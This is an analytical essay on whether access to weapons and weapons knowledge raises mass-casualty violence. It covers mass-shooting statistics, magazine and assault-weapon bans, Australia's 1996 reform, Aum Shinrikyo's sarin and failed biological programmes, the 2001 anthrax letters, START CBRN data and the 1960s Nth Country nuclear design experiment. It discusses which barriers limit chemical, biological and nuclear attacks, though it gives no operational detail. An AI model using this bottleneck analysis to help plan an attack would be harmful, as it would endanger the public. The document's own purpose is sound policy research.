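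Silva avoids most of the missing-news problem by comparing the United States with 35 other developed countries. From 2000 to 2022, the United States had 109 public mass shootings, while the other countries combined had 35 and twice the population. The American rate per person was about six times as high. A gap that large is hard to attribute to record-keeping, though these countries differ in more than gun ownership.

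Attacks in the United States killed fewer people on average, however. Lankford found that American shooters killed an average of 6.87 people and shooters elsewhere 8.81, according to Portside. Silva found a similar gap. The United States had 76 percent of the attacks in his 36 countries and 70 percent of the deaths, so the average attack in the other countries killed about a third more people than the average American one. One reason may be that where guns are hard to get, only the most determined attackers get them. Chance also plays a part, because a single massacre on the Norwegian island of Utøya adds about two deaths to the average for the other 35 countries. Easy access to guns seems to have increased the number of attacks much more than the number of people killed in each.

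Guns make attacks much deadlier than knives do. Silva counts 52 public mass shootings worldwide that killed ten or more people between 2000 and 2022, and only five stabbings that did. On the same day in December 2012, a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and a man with a knife attacked 24 people at a primary school in Chenpeng, China, all of whom survived.

### The American trend

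The number of mass shootings in the United States depends heavily on the definition, as RAND (2026) notes in concluding its ten-year review of gun research. The Gun Violence Archive, the broadest of the well-known counts, includes any shooting in which four or more people are shot. *Mass Shootings in the US Fast Facts* (Boschma, Merrill and Murphy-Teixidor, 2026) reports 407 of these in 2025, down from a peak of 690 in 2021. Most have little in common with the massacres people usually have in mind. *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) counts only shootings in public places with random or symbolic victims, and excludes gang violence and organized militant attacks. It found 20 such shootings in 2025, in which 36 people were killed. None killed more than four people, so none reached the threshold of ten for a mass-casualty attack.

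By early December 2025, the United States had seen 17 mass killings that year, meaning four or more deaths by any weapon, the fewest since 2006, according to AP News' *Mass killings in 2025 in the US hit the lowest level* (2025). The criminologist James Alan Fox thinks this is a return to normal after a spike in 2018 and 2019, and he is not confident that the number will fall further. But the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* (2018, last updated October 2026) lists 518 public mass shootings since 1966 and describes a steady long-run rise in their frequency.

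The largest attacks have also become more common. *The Effect of Large-Capacity Magazine Bans on High-Fatality Mass Shootings, 1990–2017* (Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway, 2019) lists American shootings with six or more deaths, compiled from news archives and official records. Thirteen of them killed at least ten people, with two between 1990 and 2006 and 11 between 2007 and 2017. The record death toll rose from 32 at Virginia Tech in 2007 to 49 at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 and 58 in Las Vegas in 2017.

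Access alone can't explain this timing, because Americans could buy semi-automatic pistols throughout the twentieth century and AR-15 rifles from the 1960s. Attackers' choice of weapons did change. Peterson and Densley find assault-style weapons in 60 percent of public mass shootings since 2020, about twice the share for the whole period since 1966. They also say that some attackers study earlier ones and treat past shootings as a script, and that some people in online communities fixate on death tolls. As with dynamite, the weapon may have been available for decades before many people wanted to use it this way.

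### Do bigger magazines mean more deaths?

A magazine holds a gun's cartridges and feeds them into it. Most American laws that limit magazine capacity set the maximum at ten cartridges, on the reasoning that an attacker who has to reload more often gives people time to run, hide or fight back. A federal ban on making and selling larger magazines for civilians lasted from September 1994 to September 2004, and several states have had their own bans.

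Klarevas and colleagues compared death tolls in 69 shootings by whether the attacker used a large magazine. Attackers used one in 44 shootings and did not in 16, and the other nine cases are unknown. The average death toll was 11.8 with a large magazine and 7.3 without, or 62 percent higher. The medians were much closer, at 8 and 7. The Las Vegas and Orlando attacks account for much of the gap between the averages. Without them, the average for large magazines falls to 9.8.

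They then compared places and years with and without a ban, counting every state as having one while the federal ban was in force.

| 1990–2017, shootings with six or more deaths | No ban in force | Ban in force |
|---|---|---|
| Shootings a year per billion people | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| Those with large magazines | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Those without large magazines | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Deaths per shooting | 10.9 | 8.2 |

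The third row is the most persuasive. Places with bans had fewer shootings of the kind the bans were meant to prevent, but not of the other kind. If these places had simply been more peaceful, they should have had fewer of both. The difference remained after controlling for ten other factors, including income, unemployment and gun ownership.

Some doubts remain. The third row is based on only 16 shootings. The list has none between December 1993 and April 1999. The federal law let people keep the large magazines they already had, so something besides a shortage of magazines probably helps explain that gap. Attackers used large magazines in at least six of the 12 shootings that occurred under the federal ban. When Klarevas and colleagues separated federal from state bans, the link between the bans and shootings of all kinds was often too weak to rule out chance. They acknowledge that such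 a small sample may exaggerate the effect. Klarevas had also served as an expert for Colorado and California in lawsuits over magazine laws.

The criminologist Gary Kleck doubts that reloading matters much. In *Large-Capacity Magazines and the Casualty Counts in Mass Shootings* (2016), he reviewed news reports of 23 large shootings from 1994 to 2013 and found just one in which bystanders may have stopped the attacker as he tried to reload. This is useful evidence on how often bystanders intervene during a reload, but the count would miss people who escaped during a pause, and few news reports would mention them.

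Studies of gun type face a similar difficulty. *Firearm Type and Number of People Killed* (Barnard, Wright-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) examined 184 public shootings. The median number of deaths was six when the attacker had an assault weapon and five when he did not, while the median number of wounded was six and two, respectively. But 82 percent of the attackers with assault weapons had brought more than one gun, compared with 40 percent of the others, so they may have been better prepared or more intent on killing. Everytown (2026), a group that campaigns for gun control, reports 400 percent more victims when an attacker has an assault weapon or a large magazine. Its figure covers 2016 to 2025, which includes the Las Vegas attack, where one man shot hundreds of people.

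RAND's reviewers rated the evidence that magazine bans reduce mass shootings as "limited" and the evidence on assault weapon bans as "inconclusive". NRA-ILA (2026), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, quotes these ratings to argue against both bans. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada*, which covers 1974 to 2020, found no clear change in deaths after the country limited magazines and banned some military-style guns. Larger magazines very likely add deaths in the worst attacks, where the shooter fires hundreds of rounds into a crowd, but it is much less certain that a ban prevents those attacks in a country that already has millions of large magazines.

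### Australia after 1996

On 28 April 1996 a man with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. In response, Australia's governments banned most civilians from owning semi-automatic and pump-action rifles and shotguns, bought back those already owned, and tightened licensing. *Australia's 1996 Gun Law Reforms* (Chapman, Alpers and colleagues, 2006) counted 13 mass shootings with 112 deaths in the 18 years up to and including 1996, and none in the next ten and a half years.

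The dispute is about how much a period without mass shootings can prove when they are rare anyway. At the old rate, Australia would have had seven or eight in that period. If they happened independently and at random, the chance of having none was about one in 2,000. But one mass shooting can inspire another, so they may not be independent, and a cluster can end by itself. Governments are also most likely to act right after an extraordinarily bad year, when the numbers are likely to fall anyway.

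New Zealand, by comparison, banned such weapons only after a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019, yet Silva records no earlier public mass shooting there from 2000 onwards. A country can therefore go many years without a public mass shooting even without a ban, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because New Zealand has about a fifth of Australia's population. At Australia's old rate per head, it would have had only about three mass shootings in those 19 years, and having none would not be very surprising.

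Baker and McPhedran, in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, used the trends before 1996 to forecast homicides, suicides and accidental deaths, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Only gun suicides fell in a way that the reform might explain. Gun homicides fell faster after 1996, by about 7.5 percent a year instead of 3 percent, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant. These results don't contradict the finding on mass shootings, which make up a tiny part of homicides.

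Australia's run of years without a mass shooting ended in 2018, when a man in Western Australia shot dead six members of his family. On 14 December 2025 two gunmen, a father and son, killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father had a gun licence and legally owned six guns, so they were types that the reform still allowed. Australia's laws did not end mass shootings, but the yearly rate of shootings with five or more victims fell by about nine-tenths. There were 13 in the 18 years before the reform and two in the 29 years to the end of 2025. Deaths in these shootings fell almost as steeply, from about six a year to fewer than one.

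The reform probably deserves some of the credit, though we can't tell from the numbers how much. If it saved lives, it did so by restricting which guns people could own and who could get a licence, not by making guns scarce. Seven months before the Bondi attack, *Australian gun control* (Predavec, Grundy and Campbell, 2025) reported that Australia had more guns than ever before and still had no national register.

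### A bomb and guns in the same hands

Comparing different attackers can't show whether the weapon or the person made the difference. On 22 July 2011, a far-right extremist in Norway used both a bomb and guns within a few hours. He set off a fertilizer bomb in a van outside government offices in Oslo, killing eight people. He then drove to the island of Utøya, where the youth wing of the Labour Party was holding its summer camp. He shot dead 67 people there, and two more died trying to escape, one in a fall and one by drowning. He had spent months making the bomb on a rented farm, and he had bought the semi-automatic rifle and pistol legally.

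The guns killed more than eight times as many people as the bomb and took far less work, but the circumstances also differed. The bomb went off on a Friday afternoon in the holiday season, when many of the office staff had gone home. On Utøya, several hundred people, most of them young, could escape only by swimming, and the gunman had over an hour before the police arrived. The bomb also helped him by drawing the police and emergency services to central Oslo. With a fuller building or a faster police response, the difference would have been much smaller.

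An attack in New Orleans shows how much the setting matters. Early on 1 January 2025, a man drove a truck into the crowds on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. He then got out and opened fire with a semi-automatic rifle. Schildkraut and colleagues record that he shot five people, two of them police officers, before the police killed him. All five survived. A rifle lets an attacker keep killing until someone stops him, which took more than an hour on Utøya and very little time in a city centre full of police.

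### Guns made at home

Laws that restrict what shops sell do less to stop someone who can make a gun. Cronin describes in the roundtable how extremists and radical libertarians share files for 3D-printed guns over encrypted platforms. Copying a file is free, and there is no seller who could turn the buyer away or call the police.

The best-known attempt at a massacre with home-made guns mostly failed. On 9 October 2019, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, a far-right gunman tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with about 50 people inside. He carried several home-made guns, some with printed parts, and one of his stated aims was to prove that improvised weapons worked. The locked door held, and his guns jammed repeatedly. He killed a woman in the street and a man in a kebab shop. The door probably saved more lives than the jams did, but the jams let at least one person escape.

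Home-made guns have since become much more common in the United States. Police there recovered about 27,000 suspected home-made guns in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, according to figures the federal firearms bureau published in January 2025. Many were built from commercial kits of parts, which takes less skill than printing a gun. Mass shooters have had little reason to use either kind. In at least ten of the 20 American public mass shootings that Schildkraut and colleagues list for 2025, the attacker had a gun from an established manufacturer such as Glock, Taurus or Smith & Wesson. The make is not public for several of the others, so a few of those attackers may have used home-made guns.

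Attackers have used home-made guns to kill individuals. In July 2022 a man in Japan, where civilians can hardly get handguns, assassinated the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a home-made gun. Police said the gun used to kill the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024 was at least partly 3D-printed. Both killers got close to one victim and needed only a few shots, so a crude or unreliable gun was enough. To shoot dead ten or more people, an attacker needs a gun that keeps working, and the attackers at Port Arthur, Utøya, Las Vegas and Christchurch all used factory-made guns.

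## What followed when chemical and biological weapons knowledge became public?

Printed instructions for weapons are much older than files for 3D-printed guns. In 1885 the anarchist Johann Most published *The Science of Revolutionary Warfare*, a handbook on explosives and poisons. Larabee's *The Wrong Hands* traces do-it-yourself manuals from Most's book through *The Anarchist Cookbook* of 1971 to the web pages that the Boston Marathon bombers read. *Shelf Help*, Pacific Standard's review of her history, mentions less famous titles such as *How to Kill* and *The Poisoner's Handbook*.

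People with scientific training had better sources. German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s while looking for pesticides, and after World War II textbooks, journals and patents described much of the chemistry. Microbiologists publish research on dangerous bacteria because doctors and vaccine makers need it. Long before the internet, a student in a university library could learn a lot about how these weapons work. Online magazines later published simpler instructions that anyone could copy for free. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched the best known of these magazines, *Inspire*, in 2010.

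Nobody seems to have counted how many attackers used such manuals. *The Anarchist Cookbook* has sold more than two million copies, according to Big Think, and British prosecutors have often used possession of it as evidence in terrorism cases. But police search suspects' homes and not those of other buyers, so these cases don't show what share of buyers turn to violence. If 100 buyers had killed someone with the book's help, that would be fewer than one for every 20,000 copies sold. Larabee's history of the manuals is mostly about free speech and how governments reacted to them, as Randall Law points out in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, so it doesn't settle how many attackers used them.

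The manuals also vary in quality. William Powell was 19 when he wrote *The Anarchist Cookbook*, and people who work with explosives have long warned that some of its recipes endanger the reader. Other instructions worked, including those in *Inspire* that the Boston bombers used to kill three people. In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland murdered three people after reading the manual *Hit Man*, whose publisher later settled a lawsuit with the victims' families and stopped selling it. Both attacks were fairly simple. Amateur manuals have promoted ricin, a plant poison, for decades, and many plotters have tried to make it, but no one has carried out a mass-casualty attack with it.

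### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more than written instructions. Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig led a team that interviewed the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) found that the cult's usual obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill, and rarely a lack of money, information or materials.

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, renamed himself Shoko Asahara and predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. A University of Pittsburgh lecture puts its net worth in March 1995 at an estimated $1.5 billion. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research,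 writes that it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

In 1990 Asahara and his followers ran for parliament and won almost no votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation led them to try to start the apocalypse themselves. They pursued many weapons at once and rarely stuck with one for long. They bought land in Australia to look for uranium, acquired a Russian military helicopter, and planned to make 1,000 automatic rifles.

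Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed completely. In 1990 the group tried to produce botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and made an estimated 450 tons of yellow liquid. It had no effect on mice. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but did not get sick. The group sprayed it from trucks anyway, near two US naval bases, Narita airport, Japan's parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police didn't notice the attacks.

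In 1992 the cult obtained a strain of anthrax meant for vaccines, which was useless as a weapon. Danzig's team thinks they may have hoped to make it lethal through genetic engineering, though Bleek considers this almost certainly beyond their abilities. In 1993 they released tons of foul-smelling liquid from the roof of a building in a residential area. One member recalled that a pump "spouted like a whale", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the launch of Danzig's study. Neighbours complained, and the police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack two years later.

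Asahara concluded from these failures that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

The cult's chemists did better. Japan's Ministry of Justice reports in *Other Violent Incidents* that Aum built and tried to run a plant for sarin, a nerve agent, from about November 1993 to late December 1994. About 100 members worked on it, according to Danzig's team, but it never reached the factory-scale production Asahara wanted. The chemists made the sarin for the attacks on a small scale in a laboratory.

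On 27 June 1994, cult members released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 140. On 20 March 1995, they released it on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush. The ministry counts 13 deaths in Tokyo and more than 5,800 injured people who received compensation. Totals from other sources differ slightly, partly because some victims died years later. CNAS gives 20 deaths for the two attacks, one fewer than the ministry's figures.

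Aum's attacks killed few people compared with other attacks on crowds, even though the group had a lot of money and many members. The Madrid train bombers killed nearly 15 times as many people as Aum did in Tokyo. However, Aum attacked in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and it had lost most of its sarin a few months earlier. The 13 deaths in Tokyo are therefore a poor estimate of what it could have done with another year.

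### Skill, time and the police

Danzig attributed the difference between the two programmes to the skills they required. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", he said at the launch, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had studied viruses and had little practice with bacteria, so he lacked this tacit knowledge. Endo and other leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, which made mistakes harder to correct.

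In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), the political scientist Rosenau likewise took Aum's failure as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is very hard, even for a rich and motivated group. Bleek agrees that it is harder than people often suggest, but he blames much of the failure on bungling. A more careful group might have hired a bacteriologist, tested its product properly, and stopped when the mice survived.

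Bleek also argues that Aum faced several problems, any one of which could have been enough to make it fail. It never got a harmful strain. If it had, it would probably have struggled to grow it, avoid infecting its own members, and spread it effectively. If a hypothetical group had an even chance of completing each of these four steps, independently of the others, its overall chance of success would be one in 16. Help that guaranteed one step would raise this to only one in eight, while help that guaranteed all four would make success certain. How much a new source of knowledge matters therefore depends on how many of the steps it helps with.

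Practice also takes time. "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error", Danzig's team wrote, as quoted in Fox News' *Study*. Aum had about five years, largely because the police left it alone in a pursuit Danzig called "remarkably lax". But the few times the police did act, they set the cult back. When they arrested three leaders over a land purchase in the autumn of 1990, the others feared a raid and dismantled the cult's chemical and biological facilities. After a newspaper reported traces of sarin near its compound on New Year's Day 1995, the cult destroyed most of what it had.

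But the police did not follow up quickly. After Matsumoto they spent months suspecting a local man whose wife had been poisoned. In January 1995 an American analyst, Kyle Olson, suggested that terrorists had used Matsumoto as a rehearsal and would attack the Tokyo subway next, according to a US Senate staff report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The same report says that conclusive evidence against Aum emerged only after the arrests that followed the Tokyo attack.

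Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw criminal investigations at Japan's National Police Agency, later said he felt responsible for the "indecision". In The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), he says the police had planned to search the cult's buildings as early as 22 March 1995, two days after the attack. An earlier raid might not have prevented the attack, because the prospect of a raid prompted Aum to attack when it did. But a search in 1993, when neighbours complained about the smell, would have come before the cult had made much sarin.

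### The anthrax letters

Rosenau's article came out in the summer of 2001. A few weeks later, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Bleek writes that this case and Aum's are the only two known non-state efforts to make and spread biological weapons through the air, and the only two to make and spread anthrax by any means.

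The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from, so the case against him rests partly on circumstantial evidence.

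If the FBI is right, one insider carried out a deadly biological attack after Aum, a cult with thousands of members and millions of dollars, had failed to do so. His job had given him the skill, the equipment and a lethal strain, so he did not need a manual. That makes it hard to argue that Aum failed because biological attacks are impossible for small groups. It also means that the spread of published knowledge had little to do with the deadliest known biological attack by a non-state actor in recent decades.

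The sender could probably have killed more than five people. Some of the letters told the recipients to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender wanted to frighten people more than to kill as many as possible. But insiders who want to attack are evidently very rare. Thousands of people have worked with dangerous pathogens since the 1970s, and none of the others is known to have carried out a comparable attack.

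Even outsiders backed by a large organization have had trouble acquiring biological weapons. Before 2001, al-Qaeda tried to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan. The University of Maryland's *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes the effort as "mildly serious", poorly carried out and without results.

Insiders also matter for chemical attacks, which can require much less skill. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal group in Hawaii released an irritating fumigant in nightclubs five times. The group owned a termite-control company, which gave it a legitimate supply, and it burgled competitors for more. It also had access to a considerably more dangerous chemical.

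### The count since 1990

Famous cases can give a misleading picture, so it helps to look at all the attacks researchers have found. The current version of START's database of ideologically motivated CBRN events, the successor to POICN, lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024 (Binder 2025, *Foundational Datasets*). In 284 of them, somebody carried out or attempted an attack. The other 309 include plots that the plotters abandoned or the police stopped.

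At least 65 of the 284 attacks killed someone through the chemical, biological or radiological material itself. That is about 23 percent, although the report gives 31.3 percent, which doesn't match its own counts. For another 28 attacks, there is too little public information to tell whether the material killed anyone. Known deaths total 546 over 35 years, which is fewer than 16 a year and about two per attack. Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb in Oklahoma City alone killed almost a third as many people.

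The two sarin attacks account for only 21 of the 546 deaths, so most people died in lesser-known attacks. The injury figures are less reliable. Binder gives at least 5,845 for all the attacks, barely more than the number of people Japan compensated for Tokyo alone. START must therefore be using a much lower figure for Tokyo. Many of those who went to hospital that day had mild symptoms, and *Tokyo subway sarin attack*, an encyclopedia article, lists about 1,000 injured.

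Chemicals featured in 83.5 percent of the attacks. Only 28 attacks involved a biological agent, and all the biological attacks since 2011 have used toxins. Toxins are poisons produced by living things, and they cannot spread from person to person. The last radiological attack in the database was in 2009. Binder writes that sophisticated biological work is extremely uncommon and limited to criminal insiders. The anthrax letters fit that description, while Aum's biological programme was large but not very sophisticated.

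Many of the attackers weren't trying to kill large numbers of people. Opponents of abortion account for 22 events, all of them attacks, and in the 1990s such attackers often used a foul-smelling acid to close clinics. By contrast, Islamist groups and individuals account for 199 events, but only 70 of these reached an attempted attack. The total is hard to interpret because it counts a stink attack and a plot to poison a city as one event each. For the same reason, the average death toll is a poor guide to what a more ambitious attacker would achieve.

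The number of events rose quickly in the early 1990s and has generally declined since about 2000, apart from some years with high counts. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events. The latest figures may rise a little, because START often learns of plots years later, when a case comes to trial or a government releases information. But the decline has lasted too long for these delays to explain all of it.

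### Insurgents

At least 122 of the 284 attacks, or 43 percent, took place where an insurgency was under way. Two of the three largest surges came from insurgents in Iraq and Syria: al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. The other came from Aum in the early 1990s. Nine of the 12 attacks in 2010 were in Afghanistan. All the recorded attacks since 2021 have been in Ukraine and Russia.

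Binder thinks researchers have for decades wrongly treated insurgents' use of chemicals as ordinary terrorism. Insurgents often use chemicals as battlefield weapons, against soldiers who may have no masks or training. Insurgents also tend to have more money and a safer place to work than terrorist cells do. Islamic State held Mosul, a city with factories and a university, for three years. That gave it the time Danzig's team considers essential, without having to rely on the police to ignore its work.

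Over the past 40 years, insurgents' chemical attacks have become more sophisticated, in both the agents and the ways of using them. This is the clearest sign of progress in the record, but it is limited to chemical weapons. Binder finds very little sign of serious biological or radiological work by insurgents. It is also unclear how much the spread of knowledge contributed, because the same groups gained territory, recruits and industrial chemicals.

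The decline in events since 2000 therefore partly reflects the course of particular wars. When Islamic State lost its territory, its attacks stopped, although plots linked to it in other countries continued for another year or two. START records 36 abandoned or intercepted plots between 2015 and 2020. The trend could reverse if a well-organized insurgent group finds chemical weapons useful in a new war, even if public knowledge stays the same.

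### Why the totals differ

Medical researchers who searched the older Global Terrorism Database found 390 CBRN incidents from 1970 to 2018, about one in 500 of the attacks in the database. They counted 930 deaths from these incidents. Their count includes fewer incidents than Binder's report but far more deaths.

| Record | Period | Incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| START's ideological CBRN events | 1990–2024 | 593, including 284 attacks or attempts | 546 |
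| Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2018 | 390 attacks or attempts | 930 |
| START's criminal CBRN events | Mainly 2014–2023 | 71, including 48 attacks or attempts | 64 |

The 390 incidents should be compared with Binder's 284 attacks and attempts, not with all 593 events. The Global Terrorism Database starts 20 years earlier, but it misses some attacks that START's specialists found. In 1998, for example, the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, and the database appears to include only one of that group's attacks.

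The gap in deaths probably has more to do with how each source treats the cause of death. The Global Terrorism Database counts everyone who died in an attack. If a truck bomb also carries chlorine and the blast kills 20 people, all 20 count. Binder's 546 includes only people known to have died from the chemical, biological or radiological effects. Other researchers added up all the deaths in an earlier version of START's CBRN database, for 1990 to 2020, and got 980. The 546 figure is better for judging what these weapons add to an attacker's power, although it is probably too low because information is missing for some attacks.

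Neither total covers ordinary crime well. START's newer database of criminal events is small and experimental, but it records 64 deaths and at least 3,180 injuries, mostly within ten years. Of its cases, 62 percent are from the United States, where court records are easier to get. Some offenders wanted to hurt an employer or a business rival by attacking the public. Others caused mass injuries through ignorance or indifference.

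START has also compiled a list of 541 people who used or sought CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024. Twelve who acted alone killed at least five people each, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. The list leaves out anyone the police never identified, such as the Tylenol poisoner of 1982. The list suggests that someone without much expertise can kill a dozen or more people with a poison, and that few people with a political cause have chosen to.

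### Too difficult, or rarely tried by capable people?

One reading of this record is that knowledge was never the main barrier. If attackers had mainly lacked instructions, attacks should have risen as instructions spread. Published information has been available for generations, and the internet made it far easier to find. The number of people online grew from about 400 million in 2000 to about 5.5 billion in 2024, yet the number of CBRN events fell. Aum had the information and the money but still could not make a biological weapon.

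This is good evidence, but governments also spent much more on counterterrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Binder finds that changes in the number of failed plots seem to follow changes in enforcement. Better policing could have hidden a modest effect of wider knowledge, but is less likely to have hidden a large one, since police could not have stopped most of the attacks if thousands of people had suddenly become able to carry them out.

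The second reading is that too few capable people ever tried. Binder writes that the people in these cases generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. START's data include the education of only 148 of 541 individuals. Of those 148, 54 had some postgraduate education, but that share probably overstates their expertise, because reporters are more likely to mention a suspect's education when the suspect has a degree, and a degree in pharmacy or medicine doesn't teach anyone to make a weapon.

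There have been too few serious attempts to use biological weapons to estimate a success rate. Neither of the two efforts Bleek identifies killed ten people, but even if 78 percent of such efforts led to a mass-casualty attack, two would both fail about one time in 20. The sender of the anthrax letters may not have wanted mass casualties, which would leave Aum as the only real test. Aum was erratic and had the wrong specialist, so we can't infer from its failure how competent groups would have done.

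Chemical weapons are different, because there have been more than 230 chemical attacks or attempts. These and the criminal cases show that people can cause injuries and some deaths with chemicals they can buy or steal, and that attacks on the scale of Tokyo are rare. Publishing more knowledge would probably make little difference to attackers who rely on such chemicals. Groups with trained chemists and several years free of interference are the larger danger, but even Aum, which had both, killed far fewer than the thousands of people that would count as catastrophic misuse.

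The abandoned plots could help to decide between the two readings. START knows of 32 plots that the plotters gave up themselves, and in 12 of these they went on to plan a conventional attack. In Britain in 2016, for example, a couple switched from ricin to a homemade bomb. If most plotters gave up because they couldn't find instructions, better instructions would have produced more attacks. If they had instructions but couldn't carry them out, only something closer to a patient teacher would have helped. If they found bombs more convenient, neither would have made much difference. The distinction between instructions and teaching also matters for AI help with biology. Binder recommends studying these cases in more depth, because public sources rarely give the plotters' reasons.

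The lack of a biological catastrophe so far is good evidence that libraries, manuals and websites did not by themselves make one easy. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if many more people had the practical skill, because the people who had it before 2001 were few, mostly worked in supervised laboratories, and almost never wanted to kill anyone.

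## Why has nuclear weapon knowledge not led to a nuclear attack by a non-state group?

In the 1960s the US government ran an experiment to see how far someone could get in designing a nuclear weapon from published science. Officials were thinking about other governments, not terrorists. In 1960 France had become the fourth country to test a bomb, and analysts called the question of who would be next the "Nth country" problem. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American warheads, asked a few young physicists to act as an Nth country. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the project ran from May 1964 to April 1967, and the physicists had little or no experience of nuclear physics.

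The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the project's records, after government reviewers removed large parts of them. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They communicated with their oversight committee only in writing, so that the members' reactions couldn't give them hints.

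The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took nearly three years part-time, equivalent to about three years of full-time work for one person. The final design was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device, though nobody did. The design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, with no explosion. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the project's report, later told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

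Frank did not think that any three physicists could have done this. The laboratory was selective, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But they also chose the harder of two approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and said they could have finished the other one much sooner. Scientists have published much more since then, so designing the weapon would probably not be the slowest part of the job for a capable team today.

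A group with a design would still have much to do before it had a weapon. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data (2012), objects to headlines claiming that the physicists built a bomb. The physicists never had to produce the nuclear material, make the parts, or assemble the weapon without killing themselves.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Twelve years later, the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon. Howard Morland, a freelancer, wrote the article and said he had used only unclassified sources. In March 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, first with a temporary order and then with a longer injunction.

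In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren thought the disputed article on the hydrogen bomb was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb requires a large, advanced industry and a team of resourceful scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote. He was worried that the article might help a medium-sized country, rather than terrorists, avoid dead ends and get its bomb sooner. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb then, about 26 years after the first American test.

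The secret became public before the end of the year. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a member of the public who had also worked out the secret. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979.

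In the 47 years since then, only India and North Korea have newly claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb, and many experts doubt India's claim. No non-state group is known to have built a nuclear weapon of any kind. The article may still have saved some government's scientists a few months of work without anyone outside that government knowing.

### Why the material is the chokepoint

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither can be mined. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form needed for a uranium weapon. Fuel for a typical power reactor contains 3.5 to 5 percent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, while highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 percent and weapons-grade uranium usually 90 percent or more. Enrichment is slow because the two main forms of uranium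 are chemically identical and differ only slightly in weight. Countries typically enrich uranium with thousands of centrifuges, in plants that take years to build and need specialized, export-controlled parts.

Plutonium is made in reactors. Workers then have to separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The fuel is so radioactive that they must do this by remote control behind heavy shielding.

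The Livermore records include an estimate of what it would cost a small country to make five to ten weapons a year. The estimate assumed a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium, which would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. Those costs would be roughly ten times as high in today's prices. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also spent most of its money on producing uranium and plutonium. The production sites received more than 80 percent of the money, and Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4 percent.

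Money alone would not be enough. If Aum Shinrikyo was really worth $1.5 billion, it could have paid for the complex in the Livermore estimate. But it would also have needed a hundred tons of uranium, several hundred skilled workers, and a way to run a reactor for years without any government noticing. Its search for uranium in Australia failed. A group that wants a nuclear weapon would almost certainly have to steal the fissile material, buy it from a thief, or get it from a government.

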